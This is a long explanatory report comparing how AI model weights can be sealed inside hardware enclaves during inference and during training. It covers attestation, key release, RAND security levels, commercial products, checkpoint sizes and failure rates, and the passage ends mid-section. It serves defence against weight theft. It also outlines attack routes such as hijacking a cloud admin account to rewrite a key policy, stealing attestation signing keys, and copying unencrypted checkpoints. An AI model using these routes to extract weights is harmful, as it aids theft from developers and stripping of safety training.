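# Sealing AI model weights during training compared with sealing them during inference

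## What sealing means and what training and serving do with weights

Sealing an AI model's weights means keeping them inside hardware that computes with them but never outputs them, even to the company that owns the model. The weights are the numbers a model learns from data, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Security engineers have published designs for sealing a finished model during inference, also called serving, when it only answers requests. The main design is in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, which does not cover training. The paper adds that the owner of a dangerous model may want to block everyone's direct access to the weights, including its own, from the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training. How feasible that is depends on what training does with weights, which differs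 considerably from what serving does with them.

### Weights and keys

A model's weights are numbers stored in files as large tables, which Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, calls "massive matrices". To produce an answer, a program turns the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by one table after another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of mid-2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes.

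Those files are worth stealing because they hold the result of almost everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) to run it. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one leak, and perhaps two, of models that ranked among the best of their day.

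Sealing borrows its rule from the hardware security module, or HSM. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines this as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and does cryptographic processing. The cloud provider AWS runs a key service on HSMs, which generate each key internally. Customers send in data to be encrypted, decrypted, signed or verified and get back the result, but no command returns the key in readable form. According to AWS, even its own employees cannot retrieve a key.

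Engineers call such a key non-exportable. Under RSA Security's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an early version of a widely used specification for key devices, software may switch a key's "extractable" setting off but can never switch it back on. With the setting off, the key cannot leave the device even in encrypted form.

HSMs process only small amounts of data. The most common type of key in the AWS service handles less than four kilobytes at a time. For anything bigger, the HSM protects a second key, which leaves the device and is used to encrypt the data on the customer's own machine. For a model, that arrangement would protect the key to the weights file but leave the decrypted weights in the memory of an ordinary server. Sealing is more demanding because the weights themselves must be non-exportable, like the key that stays in the HSM.

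Model weights are an awkward substitute for the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). A 256-bit AES key, the kind most often used for encryption, takes up 32 bytes, so a two-terabyte model is about 60 billion times larger. The key never changes after the HSM creates it, and a few fixed commands are enough to use it. A large model runs on many accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic) and relies on drivers, numerical libraries and research code, much of which engineers keep rewriting. Any new function in that code could leak the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position in the file, which is harmless if called once but can copy the whole model if called enough times.

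The size of model weights helps the defender in one way, because terabytes take time to move and show up on a network monitor, whereas a person can carry 32 bytes out of a building on a slip of paper. But a thief may not need to move all of that data. RAND points out that models still perform decently with weights rounded to four bits each, which would shrink a two-terabyte model to half a terabyte, and that even a quarter of some models' weights might be dangerous if stolen.

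### Enclaves, attestation and key release

RAND knew of no hardware security module (HSM) for models in 2024. The nearest existing technology is the enclave, or trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that neither the operating system nor an administrator can read its memory. Vendors sell this approach as confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the decrypted weights are then exposed in working memory during both training and inference. An enclave protects them there. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size.

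An enclave also disables debugging tools, such as breakpoints and traces, that would let an operator watch a program from outside. For AI work, the enclave must cover both the main processor and the accelerator, which holds the weights while it computes. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this, and shipped with the feature in July 2023.

The owner of the weights still needs to know that a distant machine really is running an enclave, and with the right program in it. The check runs as a short chain:

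1. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures the code, which means that it computes a short fingerprint of it.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement of which device and which code are running is an attestation.
3. A separate service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
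4. If both are in order, the service sends the enclave the key that decrypts the weights. This step is key release.

Changing one line of the program changes the fingerprint, and the service then withholds the key. The full protocol has more steps and can fail in several places, but those details belong with the design of serving systems. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference document on attestation, uses the protection of a machine-learning model as one of its standard cases. In its example, a manufacturer ships a device containing an encrypted model and wants to stop attackers, possibly including the device's buyer, from seeing the model's details.

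Attestation verifies which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If an approved program contains a function that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, it passes every check and still leaks the weights. Sealing therefore requires both an enclave and a program that cannot output weights, and someone has to read the program to confirm that it can't. This looks manageable for serving. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the enclave program as a generic loader that decrypts a model and runs it, so one well-made version could work for many models and might seldom need changing.

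### One request and one training step

To serve a request, the program runs the user's text through the weights, a calculation called the forward pass, and obtains a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Along the way it stores temporary values, which it can discard afterwards, but it does not change the weights.

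A training step begins with a batch of examples, such as passages of text. The program runs the same forward pass and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The size of the error is the loss. A second calculation then works back through the tables from the last to the first and produces the gradient, which gives the direction and size of change for each weight that would lower the loss. In the simplest method, the program multiplies the gradient *g* by a small step size *η* and subtracts the result from the old weight:

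*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*

Developers of large models generally use a more elaborate rule. The popular Adam method keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each change. These averages are the optimizer state, and a developer who saved only the weights could not resume training exactly where it left off.

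A large run divides each batch among many accelerators. Each computes a gradient from its share of the examples, and the accelerators must add up these gradients before any of them can update the weights. The run repeats this step for many thousands of batches. Because machines in a large cluster fail often, the run also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which it can restart.

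| | One serving request | One training step |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Weights; the user's text | Weights; optimizer state; a batch of training examples |
| Data written | Temporary working values; the answer | New weights; new optimizer state |
| Data leaving the machine | The answer; working values, if the model spans several machines | Gradients, at every step; a checkpoint, at intervals; progress figures for the staff |
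| Source of the input | Users, often over the internet | The developer |

A serving machine can thus treat its weights almost as an HSM treats a key. The weights are loaded once and never altered, and the outputs are tiny by comparison. A training machine has to overwrite its weights at every step, and its legitimate outgoing traffic is of the same order of size as the weights. A gradient contains one number for every weight, and a checkpoint contains all the weights and the optimizer state. Someone monitoring only the volume of data on a cable therefore could not tell a gradient from stolen weights.

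One clear advantage of training is that outsiders don't need access to it. A commercial model has to stay available to customers around the clock, and any of them could use a legitimate connection to attack it. RAND expected developers to run training on a network with no outside connection, which they cannot do with a public service.

### The attackers and the security levels

The possible thieves include foreign state hackers, the developer's own employees, the cloud company's staff, and anyone who can get physically close enough to a machine to open it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the worst case that confidential computing allows for, in which the attacker already controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave.

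Real products cover only part of the full list. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for serving on its GPUs, aims to keep weights from the administrators and support teams who run the cluster, its storage and its network. It does not claim to stop physical attacks, a dishonest administrator of the key-release service, or side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of a computation.

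The main reason to seal weights against their owner is the risk from insiders. Experts consulted by RAND estimated that bribery at an average technology company would be 60 to 80 percent likely to bring the most capable criminal groups closer to the weights, and more than 80 percent likely to do so for the most capable states. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and the estimates varied more for states than for weaker attackers. The general finding is still plausible, and bribery would help an attacker much less if no employee could read the weights.

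RAND also grades defences on five security levels, according to the attackers each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred a year, and SL5 should stop the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. Developers do not publish their levels, so only guesses are available. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and a draft standard for it has since appeared.

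RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4 and sets three conditions for it. The enclave must resist physical attack, which GPU enclaves did not do when RAND wrote its report. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stay there. The enclave must also run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, performs inference and outputs nothing except the model's response. This last condition describes serving, and a training program spread over several machines could not meet it as written because it must at least send out gradients.

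RAND gave developers two options for SL5. They could keep the weights on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data could leave each month. Or they could keep them in a new kind of hardware security module built for machine learning, which would store the weights themselves, allow inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and have no means of outputting weights. The hardware itself would enforce those limits. RAND considered this second option far more robust than anything else in its report, citing the devices that guard the master keys behind website certificates. It expected all models in production to run on such hardware.

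The paper's proposal for training was more tentative. It listed as an open problem whether and how such devices should synchronise weights with one another during a run. If initial training proved infeasible inside them, the developer would train on the isolated network and load the finished weights into new HSMs there, which would be the only storage devices allowed to leave it. Under that plan, the weights remain readable inside the network throughout initial training and become non-exportable only at the end. This leaves open whether the "use but never export" rule can hold earlier, while the developer is still making the model.

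## Sealing a finished model for serving

Sealing works best for a finished model, because the developer no longer needs to change the weights and the hardware only has to run them. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 therefore gives a standard to compare training against. It consists of a procedure for encrypting the model, a service that runs the model inside an enclave, and an environment where engineers write and build the enclave's program.

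The design assumes three parties who do not trust one another: the model's owner, the users who send it data, and the provider, usually a cloud company, whose machines run the model. The owner wants to use those machines without letting the provider, or anyone who hacks its systems, copy the weights.

### From an encrypted file to an answer

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the finished weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service guards the data key. In a common variant, the service instead holds a second key that encrypts the data key.
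2. The provider's machine starts an enclave and loads a program into it. The program contains no secrets, so all three parties can read its code. Its only connection to the outside is a fixed channel to the host, the ordinary computer around the enclave, which passes its messages on.
3. The enclave generates a one-time pair of keys, one public and one private. It includes the public key in its attestation and sends this to the key service over an encrypted connection.
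4. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts ("wraps") the data key with the one-time public key and sends back the result.
5. The enclave unwraps the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.
6. The program runs the model on users' requests and sends out the answers.

The one-time keys are necessary because every message passes through the host, which an attacker may control. The attacker can copy the wrapped key but cannot unwrap it without the private key inside the enclave. Swapping in a different public key would not help, because the hardware's signature covers the original one.

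The weights must also travel from the main processor to the accelerator. If the accelerator has its own enclave, as NVIDIA's H100 does, the program on the main processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. Alternatively, an accelerator could obtain the key itself, so the main processor would only relay data it cannot read. Engineers can attach an accelerator without an enclave to the main processor's enclave and block all other access to the accelerator, but the weights then cross the connecting link unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this version is not completely secure.

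Users' requests need separate protection. If the provider decrypts a request before passing it to the enclave, the provider can read the user's text even though the weights stay sealed. To prevent this, the user's software can encrypt the request so that only the enclave can open it. A product can therefore protect the weights, users' requests, or both.

### Checking the enclave's program

These steps keep outsiders away from the weights, but the program inside the enclave could still leak the weights. The paper therefore requires a program that does nothing with the weights beyond what inference needs, and source code that every party can audit. Whoever compiles the audited source could still add a hidden function to the version the enclave runs. The paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always compiles to an identical file. Each party can then compile its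 own copy and compare it with the published one.

Much of the code in the enclave will come from elsewhere, including parts of the operating system and numerical libraries such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of it could expose the weights, so the paper advises developers to start from an empty package and add only what the program needs. The owner must also remove each retired version from the approved list. If the key service still accepts an old program with a known flaw, an attacker can start that program, let it receive the key and exploit the flaw to read the weights.

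Engineers change a large inference service more often than this strict arrangement comfortably allows. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the paper, describes a way around this. Most of the server's software runs outside the protected area, where they can change it often because it never handles readable weights. A small loader on a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The rest of the server uses this loader as if it were an accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

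This arrangement reduces the code that needs auditing, but some of that code will still change. The signed programs compute with readable weights, so each new one gives careless or dishonest reviewers a chance to approve a program that leaks them. Anthropic was also considering a limit on how fast data can leave servers that hold readable weights, which would slow a thief even if reviewers approved a bad program. The company described the work as early and did not commit to a final design.

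### Where to keep the key

A thief who gets permission to use a key does not need to extract it from the key service, so it matters a great deal where the service runs and who can change its rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the service.

The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the model's owner. It may already be able to check attestations from that company's enclaves. The paper illustrates the weakness with a model hosted on AWS:

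- An attacker takes over the account of the model owner's AWS administrator.
- The attacker finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage and identifies the key that protects them.
- The attacker edits the key's access policy to allow decryption from the attacker's own account.
- The key service decrypts the weights as instructed.

In this example, the enclave has no flaw and the encryption works as intended. The hardware security modules (HSMs) behind the AWS service would not stop the attack, because the attacker uses the key without extracting it. The paper adds that the cloud company itself could bypass the policies, since it controls the service.

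The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, outside the cloud. An attacker who hijacks the cloud account can then no longer change the policy, but requests for the key now cross an outside network. The owner's engineers must also build a secure key service and write the code that checks attestations, which is easy to get wrong. If the code accepts a faulty signature, an attacker can substitute a malicious enclave and receive the key. An insider who controls the owner's machine remains a threat.

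The third location is inside the inference enclave. The enclave generates the key and never releases it, so no administrator at either company can grant anyone access to it. In 2024, RAND made it a condition of SL4 and SL5 that the key originate and stay in the enclave, which effectively requires this option. That condition makes sense because attackers at those levels can bribe or coerce an administrator. The paper's agreement with RAND is not independent support, because Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

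Keeping the key inside the enclave is also awkward. Some virtual-machine enclaves have no permanent storage, so they would lose the key when they shut down. Engineers can keep an enclave running at all times and hold the key in its encrypted memory. If every enclave holding the key failed, though, nobody could decrypt the weights again. The owner could keep a backup copy of the model, but it would need equally strong protection.

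Serving has the advantage that a machine needs the key only when it loads the model. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service disconnected at all other times. It also recommends logging every use of the key. The encrypted file still needs guarding, because a thief could keep it until they get a stolen key or a better way to break the encryption, such as using a quantum computer.

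### Why the design suits serving

Serving never changes the weights, so the owner can encrypt them once and every server can load the same file. The program never needs to write weights anywhere, so an auditor can reject any version that does. Because the loader is generic, one slow and expensive audit can cover many models.

Engineers can also manage without debugging tools inside the enclave. They can load an unimportant model into the same program on an ordinary machine, fix the faults there, and then move the program into the enclave. This is harder in training, where they often need to inspect the run itself.

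Besides training, the paper leaves out fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally). It also warns that an insecure backup could defeat the design. The owner normally stores the finished weights in readable form before encrypting them. The paper mentions only briefly that an owner could destroy the readable copy after encrypting the weights, or train inside an enclave from the start.

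The paper also doesn't cover the links between accelerators. It treats the accelerator as a single device, but a large model may need several, which exchange working values as they compute. Hardware makers have since closed part of this gap. NVIDIA offers encrypted links among up to eight of its Blackwell GPUs, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer Rubin rack that puts 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them into one protected zone.

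### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for serving trained models at SL5, a level RAND had judged out of reach two years earlier. The design uses special-purpose buildings and relies on the structure of the whole facility as well as on individual chips.

The design strictly separates the system's parts, so that a break-in at one does not automatically expose the others. Some parts are connected by data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A diode on the channel for incoming requests, for example, would stop a thief from sending weights out through that channel. Answers still have to leave the system, so outgoing data still needs to be controlled.

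RAND also uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, to check the rules by which protected parts of the system exchange data. It uses similar methods for the components that most need to be trustworthy. The approach extends from the overall concept down to the circuits and favours parts with as few functions as possible, because each extra function could contain a flaw for an attacker to find and gives the designers more to prove.

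The drawbacks RAND identifies are the centre's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial service that regularly updates its software would find it hard to work this way. Fixed software is less of a problem for a finished model whose owner wants the same calculation every time.

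RAND thinks such centres could be built today with proven technologies, but it also recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. Its confidence is therefore based on the maturity of the components rather than on tests in a working facility.

### Commercial products in late 2026

Several companies now sell sealed serving in a less restrictive form. Most of their products follow the same basic sequence of attestation and key release, but they differ in what they hide and from whom.

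Some sealing systems protect a model's weights from the customer who runs it. In a blueprint from NVIDIA, a developer delivers an encrypted model to a customer's own data centre, and a key-release service unlocks it only after checking the hardware and software there. The customer's data stays on site, and the developer never sees the requests or answers. Fortanix (2025), a security company, announced a similar product in which an HSM controls key release. According to NVIDIA, SpaceXAI and the computer maker Dell use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and the speech company Deepgram does so with Fortanix.

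Other products protect the weights from a cloud provider. NVIDIA launched one, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of frontier models rent whole servers and manage the software themselves. Sina listed Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Confidential Bare Metal is the closest commercial match to the problem that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out to solve, since frontier developers often run their models on machines they do not own.

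A third group mainly protects users. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that the Canadian developer Cohere had added confidential computing to its private serving product. Cohere's *Security Model* promises that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read a customer's prompts and responses, and the customer's software checks an attestation before it sends anything. The promise does not cover the weights. Apple's plan to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Private Cloud Compute service also concerns privacy, and NVIDIA describes the benefit as keeping users' data from everyone, including the system's builders.

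| Product | What it hides | From whom | What its attestation can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's blueprint for customer sites | Weights; customer's data | Weights from the customer; data from the developer | Approved hardware and software are running before the key arrives |
| NVIDIA Confidential Bare Metal | Weights and data | The company that owns the servers | The rented machine is in the state that the developer expects |
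| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and responses | Cohere and the cloud provider | The expected serving program is running before the customer sends data |

Kerner reported that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data. Some low-level code from the hardware and cloud companies will remain closed. Cohere says attestation can prove that this code is genuine and identify which version is running, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot audit it.

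None of these products is designed to hide the weights from the company that owns the model. The owner encrypts a copy and can keep the original, which an employee with access could still steal. The products show that the necessary technology works for serving, but they use it to protect weights from other companies, which is easier than making the weights non-exportable.

The loss of speed seems small. NVIDIA, the vendor, measured inference at up to 98 percent of its normal speed with the protections on, but notes that results depend on the workload and configuration.

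### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for controlling who can decrypt a model after it leaves the developer's servers. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. If the conditions later change, the developer can withdraw access.

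*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The machine first requests a challenge, a single-use value that stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation. Its main processor, and its GPU if the conditions require it, then produce attestations that tie together the challenge, the program's fingerprint and a key for encrypting the reply. A key broker, the standard's version of a key service, checks the signatures and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's certificates. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can read it.

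The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so a perfect score shows that the software follows the standard but gives no evidence that any particular chip keeps the weights secret. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. This is better evidence, but Pogorelec points out that a developer must still test the machine it plans to use.

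### Physical attacks and side channels

Sealed serving depends on secrets inside the chip, and someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to extract them. In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on server enclaves, some of which used inexpensive equipment connected between the processor and its memory. An attacker might use such methods to read protected data or steal the key the chip uses to sign its attestations.

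An attacker who steals a signing key can run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that it is an approved program in a genuine enclave. The key service then releases the decryption key to the attacker's machine. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not show whether the signing key is still inside its chip or an attacker has extracted it. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen signing key, but only after someone discovers the theft, and by then the attacker may already have the weights.

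Side channels can leak information without anyone opening the machine. Most would take a long time to leak a large model, but an attacker may need only the 32-byte key that decrypts its weights.

NVIDIA's threat model for serving excludes physical attacks and side channels. Cohere lists side channels as a remaining risk, along with attacks that need deep physical access, such as measuring a chip's power use or probing its circuits. Anthropic planned to rely on its computing providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from one another. Judging by these exclusions, current products do not meet RAND's requirement that an SL4 enclave resist physical attack.

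Restricting physical access is the obvious supplement, and RAND includes it in its secure data centres. A developer has less control over who can touch the machines if it rents them around the world or ships encrypted models to customers' own buildings. Training happens at far fewer sites, so they are easier to guard, but a training run inside the same enclaves would have the same hardware weaknesses and would also have to let the weights change.

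## Changing weights, optimizer state and the copies that checkpoints make

The weights change at every step of a training run, so the developer has no single file to lock, as they would with a finished model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds. At that pace, an encrypted copy of the weights is soon out of date. The training program also reads and rewrites several other large sets of numbers at each step. It must regularly copy most of them out of the accelerators, because a hardware failure could otherwise destroy weeks of work.

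### One Adam update

In the equations for an Adam update, *m* and *v* stand for the running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. At each step, the program mixes the new gradient *g* into both:

*m*(new) = *β*₁ × *m*(old) + (1 − *β*₁) × *g*

*v*(new) = *β*₂ × *v*(old) + (1 − *β*₂) × *g*²

The settings *β*₁ and *β*₂ are a little below 1 and control how slowly old gradients fade. Both averages start at zero, so the program scales them up early in the run to correct for the low start. It then changes the weight:

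*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

Here *η* is the step size and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √*v* keeps a weight with large gradients from moving much further than one with small gradients.

Large training runs usually use mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which are faster to compute with but too coarse for adding up small changes. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. The program therefore applies each change to a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds the result to make the next 16-bit working copy.

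The usual count of the memory this takes goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way to split the data among accelerators:

| Data | Bytes per weight | For one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

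A server needs only the working weights, which take up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients, which the program recomputes at each step, so it takes up about 14 terabytes. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts a standard Adam checkpoint at 12 bytes per weight, leaving out the working copy because the program can recreate it by rounding the master copy. Splitting this data among more accelerators reduces each one's share but not the total (*Survey of Optimizers*, 2026).

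A checkpoint also contains some small items, such as the step number, the state of the random number generators and the run's position in the training data. Without them, the run could not continue exactly where it stopped.

### Optimizers that need less memory

Newer methods reduce the 12 bytes. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes training the model DeepSeek-V3 with both running averages in 16 bits, which brings the master copy and averages down to 8 bytes per weight. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reduce this to 5 bytes by storing a 24-bit master copy and 8-bit averages. They found no measurable loss of quality in tests that included fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights.

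Muon, another optimizer, keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Muon for most of that model and kept Adam for a few parts, including the tables that turn tokens into numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaced Adam in those tables too, with a method that also needs only one average. If both are stored as 32-bit numbers, one average and a master copy take 8 bytes per weight.

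Some methods save memory in one part of the training state but use it in another. *M+Adam* (2026) halves the size of the master copy but adds a third running average, so its standard version needs the same 8 bytes per weight as Adam with 16-bit averages.

A checkpoint for a trillion weights could therefore be about 5 to 14 terabytes. A smaller checkpoint is quicker to encrypt and store, but it gives little protection against theft because all of these methods still save the weights.

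### How often machines fail

Most large runs are synchronous, so all the accelerators must finish each step together. One failure stops the whole run and sends it back to its latest checkpoint. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes hardware failures in the newest AI data centres as daily and sometimes hourly.

Companies have published several measurements. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on two long runs by the Chinese company and cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, the 2024 model that was long the standard example. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller run.

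| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Run in *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 56 hours |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | About 12 hours, including deliberate restarts |
| ByteDance, one-month run | 9,600 | About 6 hours, including deliberate restarts |
| Meta, Llama 3 | About 16,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours, assuming eight GPUs per server |
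| Meta, largest cluster | About 100,000 | 18 minutes |

*SPARe* (2026) reports that the time between failures is generally inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. The failure rate per GPU differs between clusters, however. At the rate of the 504-GPU run, a 100,000-GPU run would fail about every 17 minutes, close to Meta's figure of 18 minutes. At Meta's own rate for 32,000 GPUs, it would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is best treated as a rough figure.

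Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and faulty GPU memory was the largest single cause. Better equipment helps, but Meta has so far increased its number of GPUs faster than it has improved their reliability.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on copying, and saving too rarely wastes more work at each failure. Let *T* be the interval between saves, *δ* the time that a save holds up training, and *M* the average time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction *δ*/*T* of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so it destroys *T*/2 of work once in every *M*, a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

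*T* = √(2 × *δ* × *M*)

Engineers call this Young and Daly's formula. If a save takes 1 minute and a failure comes every 180 minutes, the best interval is √360, or about 19 minutes. A 90-day run would then save about 6,800 times and write about 95,000 terabytes in all. Saving and lost work would each take up about 5 percent of the run's time.

The formula assumes that failures come at random. In the 504-GPU run, staff often stopped the job just after a checkpoint and lost only a few minutes, but lost two to three hours to some unexpected failures. The engineers saved checkpoints at about a third of the rate the formula gives, and lost about an hour per failure on average. *SPARe* gives a different formula for very large clusters, where restarting the machines wastes more time than repeating lost work.

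The formula's interval also depends on how long each save holds up the accelerators. ByteDance's system copies the data to ordinary memory while training continues. For a model with 256 billion weights on 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues measured a delay of 0.02 seconds per save, compared with about 13 seconds for a conventional save. With that shorter delay and a failure every 3 hours, the formula gives an interval of about 21 seconds, roughly the length of one of Meta's training steps. ByteDance saves at every step and reports an overhead below 0.9 percent. However, *FFTrainer* (2025) says that frequent checkpoints markedly slow training even when they run in the background.

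Copies to shared storage are less frequent. Meta makes one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, and Wan and colleagues describe similar intervals elsewhere. At Meta's rate, a 90-day run would make about 3,900 copies on shared storage. If the run also saved to memory at every 20-second step, it would make nearly 390,000 short-lived copies.

Not all of these copies are kept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, recommends keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting older ones automatically. Deletion is not always the default. In *An Efficient Checkpointing System for Large Machine Learning Model Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues found that old files piled up as they trained versions of the small model GPT-2, so they added a routine to delete them. Engineers need only the latest checkpoint to recover from an ordinary failure, but they have other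 reasons to keep older ones. At ByteDance, they sometimes go back several steps to confirm that new code gives the same results as the old.

### Where a checkpoint goes

A checkpoint passes through several kinds of memory and storage, and training software normally writes it unencrypted. The table shows its path from the accelerator to the jobs that use it.

| Stop | Why the data go there | Plaintext in ordinary practice |
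|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The program trains on them | Yes |
| Host memory | The accelerator can resume training while the host finishes the save | Yes, and the host's administrator can read it |
| Other machines' memory | A copy survives if the first machine fails | Yes, both there and on the network in between |
| Local disk | The machine can reload quickly | Yes |
| Shared storage | The whole run can restart, on other machines if necessary | Yes, for any account with permission to open the files |
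| Archive | Engineers can return to an earlier point | Yes, possibly for years |
| Evaluation jobs | Staff can measure how well the model is learning | Yes, on a separate set of machines |

Many storage systems encrypt their disks, which protects the data if someone steals a drive. The system still decrypts the files for any program with permission to open them, so disk encryption does little against an insider or a hijacked account.

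Plaintext can also reach host memory between saves. The Megatron Core software can free space on the GPUs by moving the master weights and running averages to the host after each update and fetching them back before the next. If the enclave covered only the accelerator, this transfer would expose the weights at every step.

Failure recovery is another way weights can be exposed. Meta's newer system trains 10 to 20 replicas, each a complete copy of the model spread over thousands of GPUs. When one replica fails, the others keep training, and healthy GPUs write their state to host memory so that the recovering ones can fetch it over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol, which does not encrypt data by itself. This method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, so a developer would be reluctant to give it up. A sealed version would have to encrypt the transfer and make sure that both ends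 are enclaves.

### What a thief would take

A thief needs only 2 of the checkpoint's 14 terabytes, or half a terabyte after rounding the weights to four bits. The optimizer's running averages matter only for continuing the run exactly. A thief who wants to train the model further can start new averages from zero, as the original run did.

A thief doesn't need the last checkpoint. One saved half an hour before the end of a 90-day run contains more than 99.9 percent of the training, and one saved a week before the end contains about 92 percent. In the stages of pretraining that Wan and colleagues describe, the model gains most of its general knowledge early, and later stages add specialist data, longer inputs and a final tuning. A copy from before those later stages would lack some abilities, but a thief could add them for much less than the whole run cost.

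A checkpoint is also easier to steal than the live weights in one respect, because it doesn't change while someone slowly copies it. A developer therefore has to protect old checkpoints almost as carefully as the finished model, and there may be far more of them.

### Encrypting checkpoints inside the hardware

The basic remedy is for the enclave to encrypt each checkpoint before any of it leaves. Every copy, from the local disk to the archive, is then unreadable without the key.

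Enclaves on ordinary processors have encrypted saved copies of a model during small-scale training. *Plinius* (2021) describes a system that keeps an encrypted copy of the model outside an Intel enclave and updates it during training. After a crash, the enclave decrypts the copy and resumes training from it.

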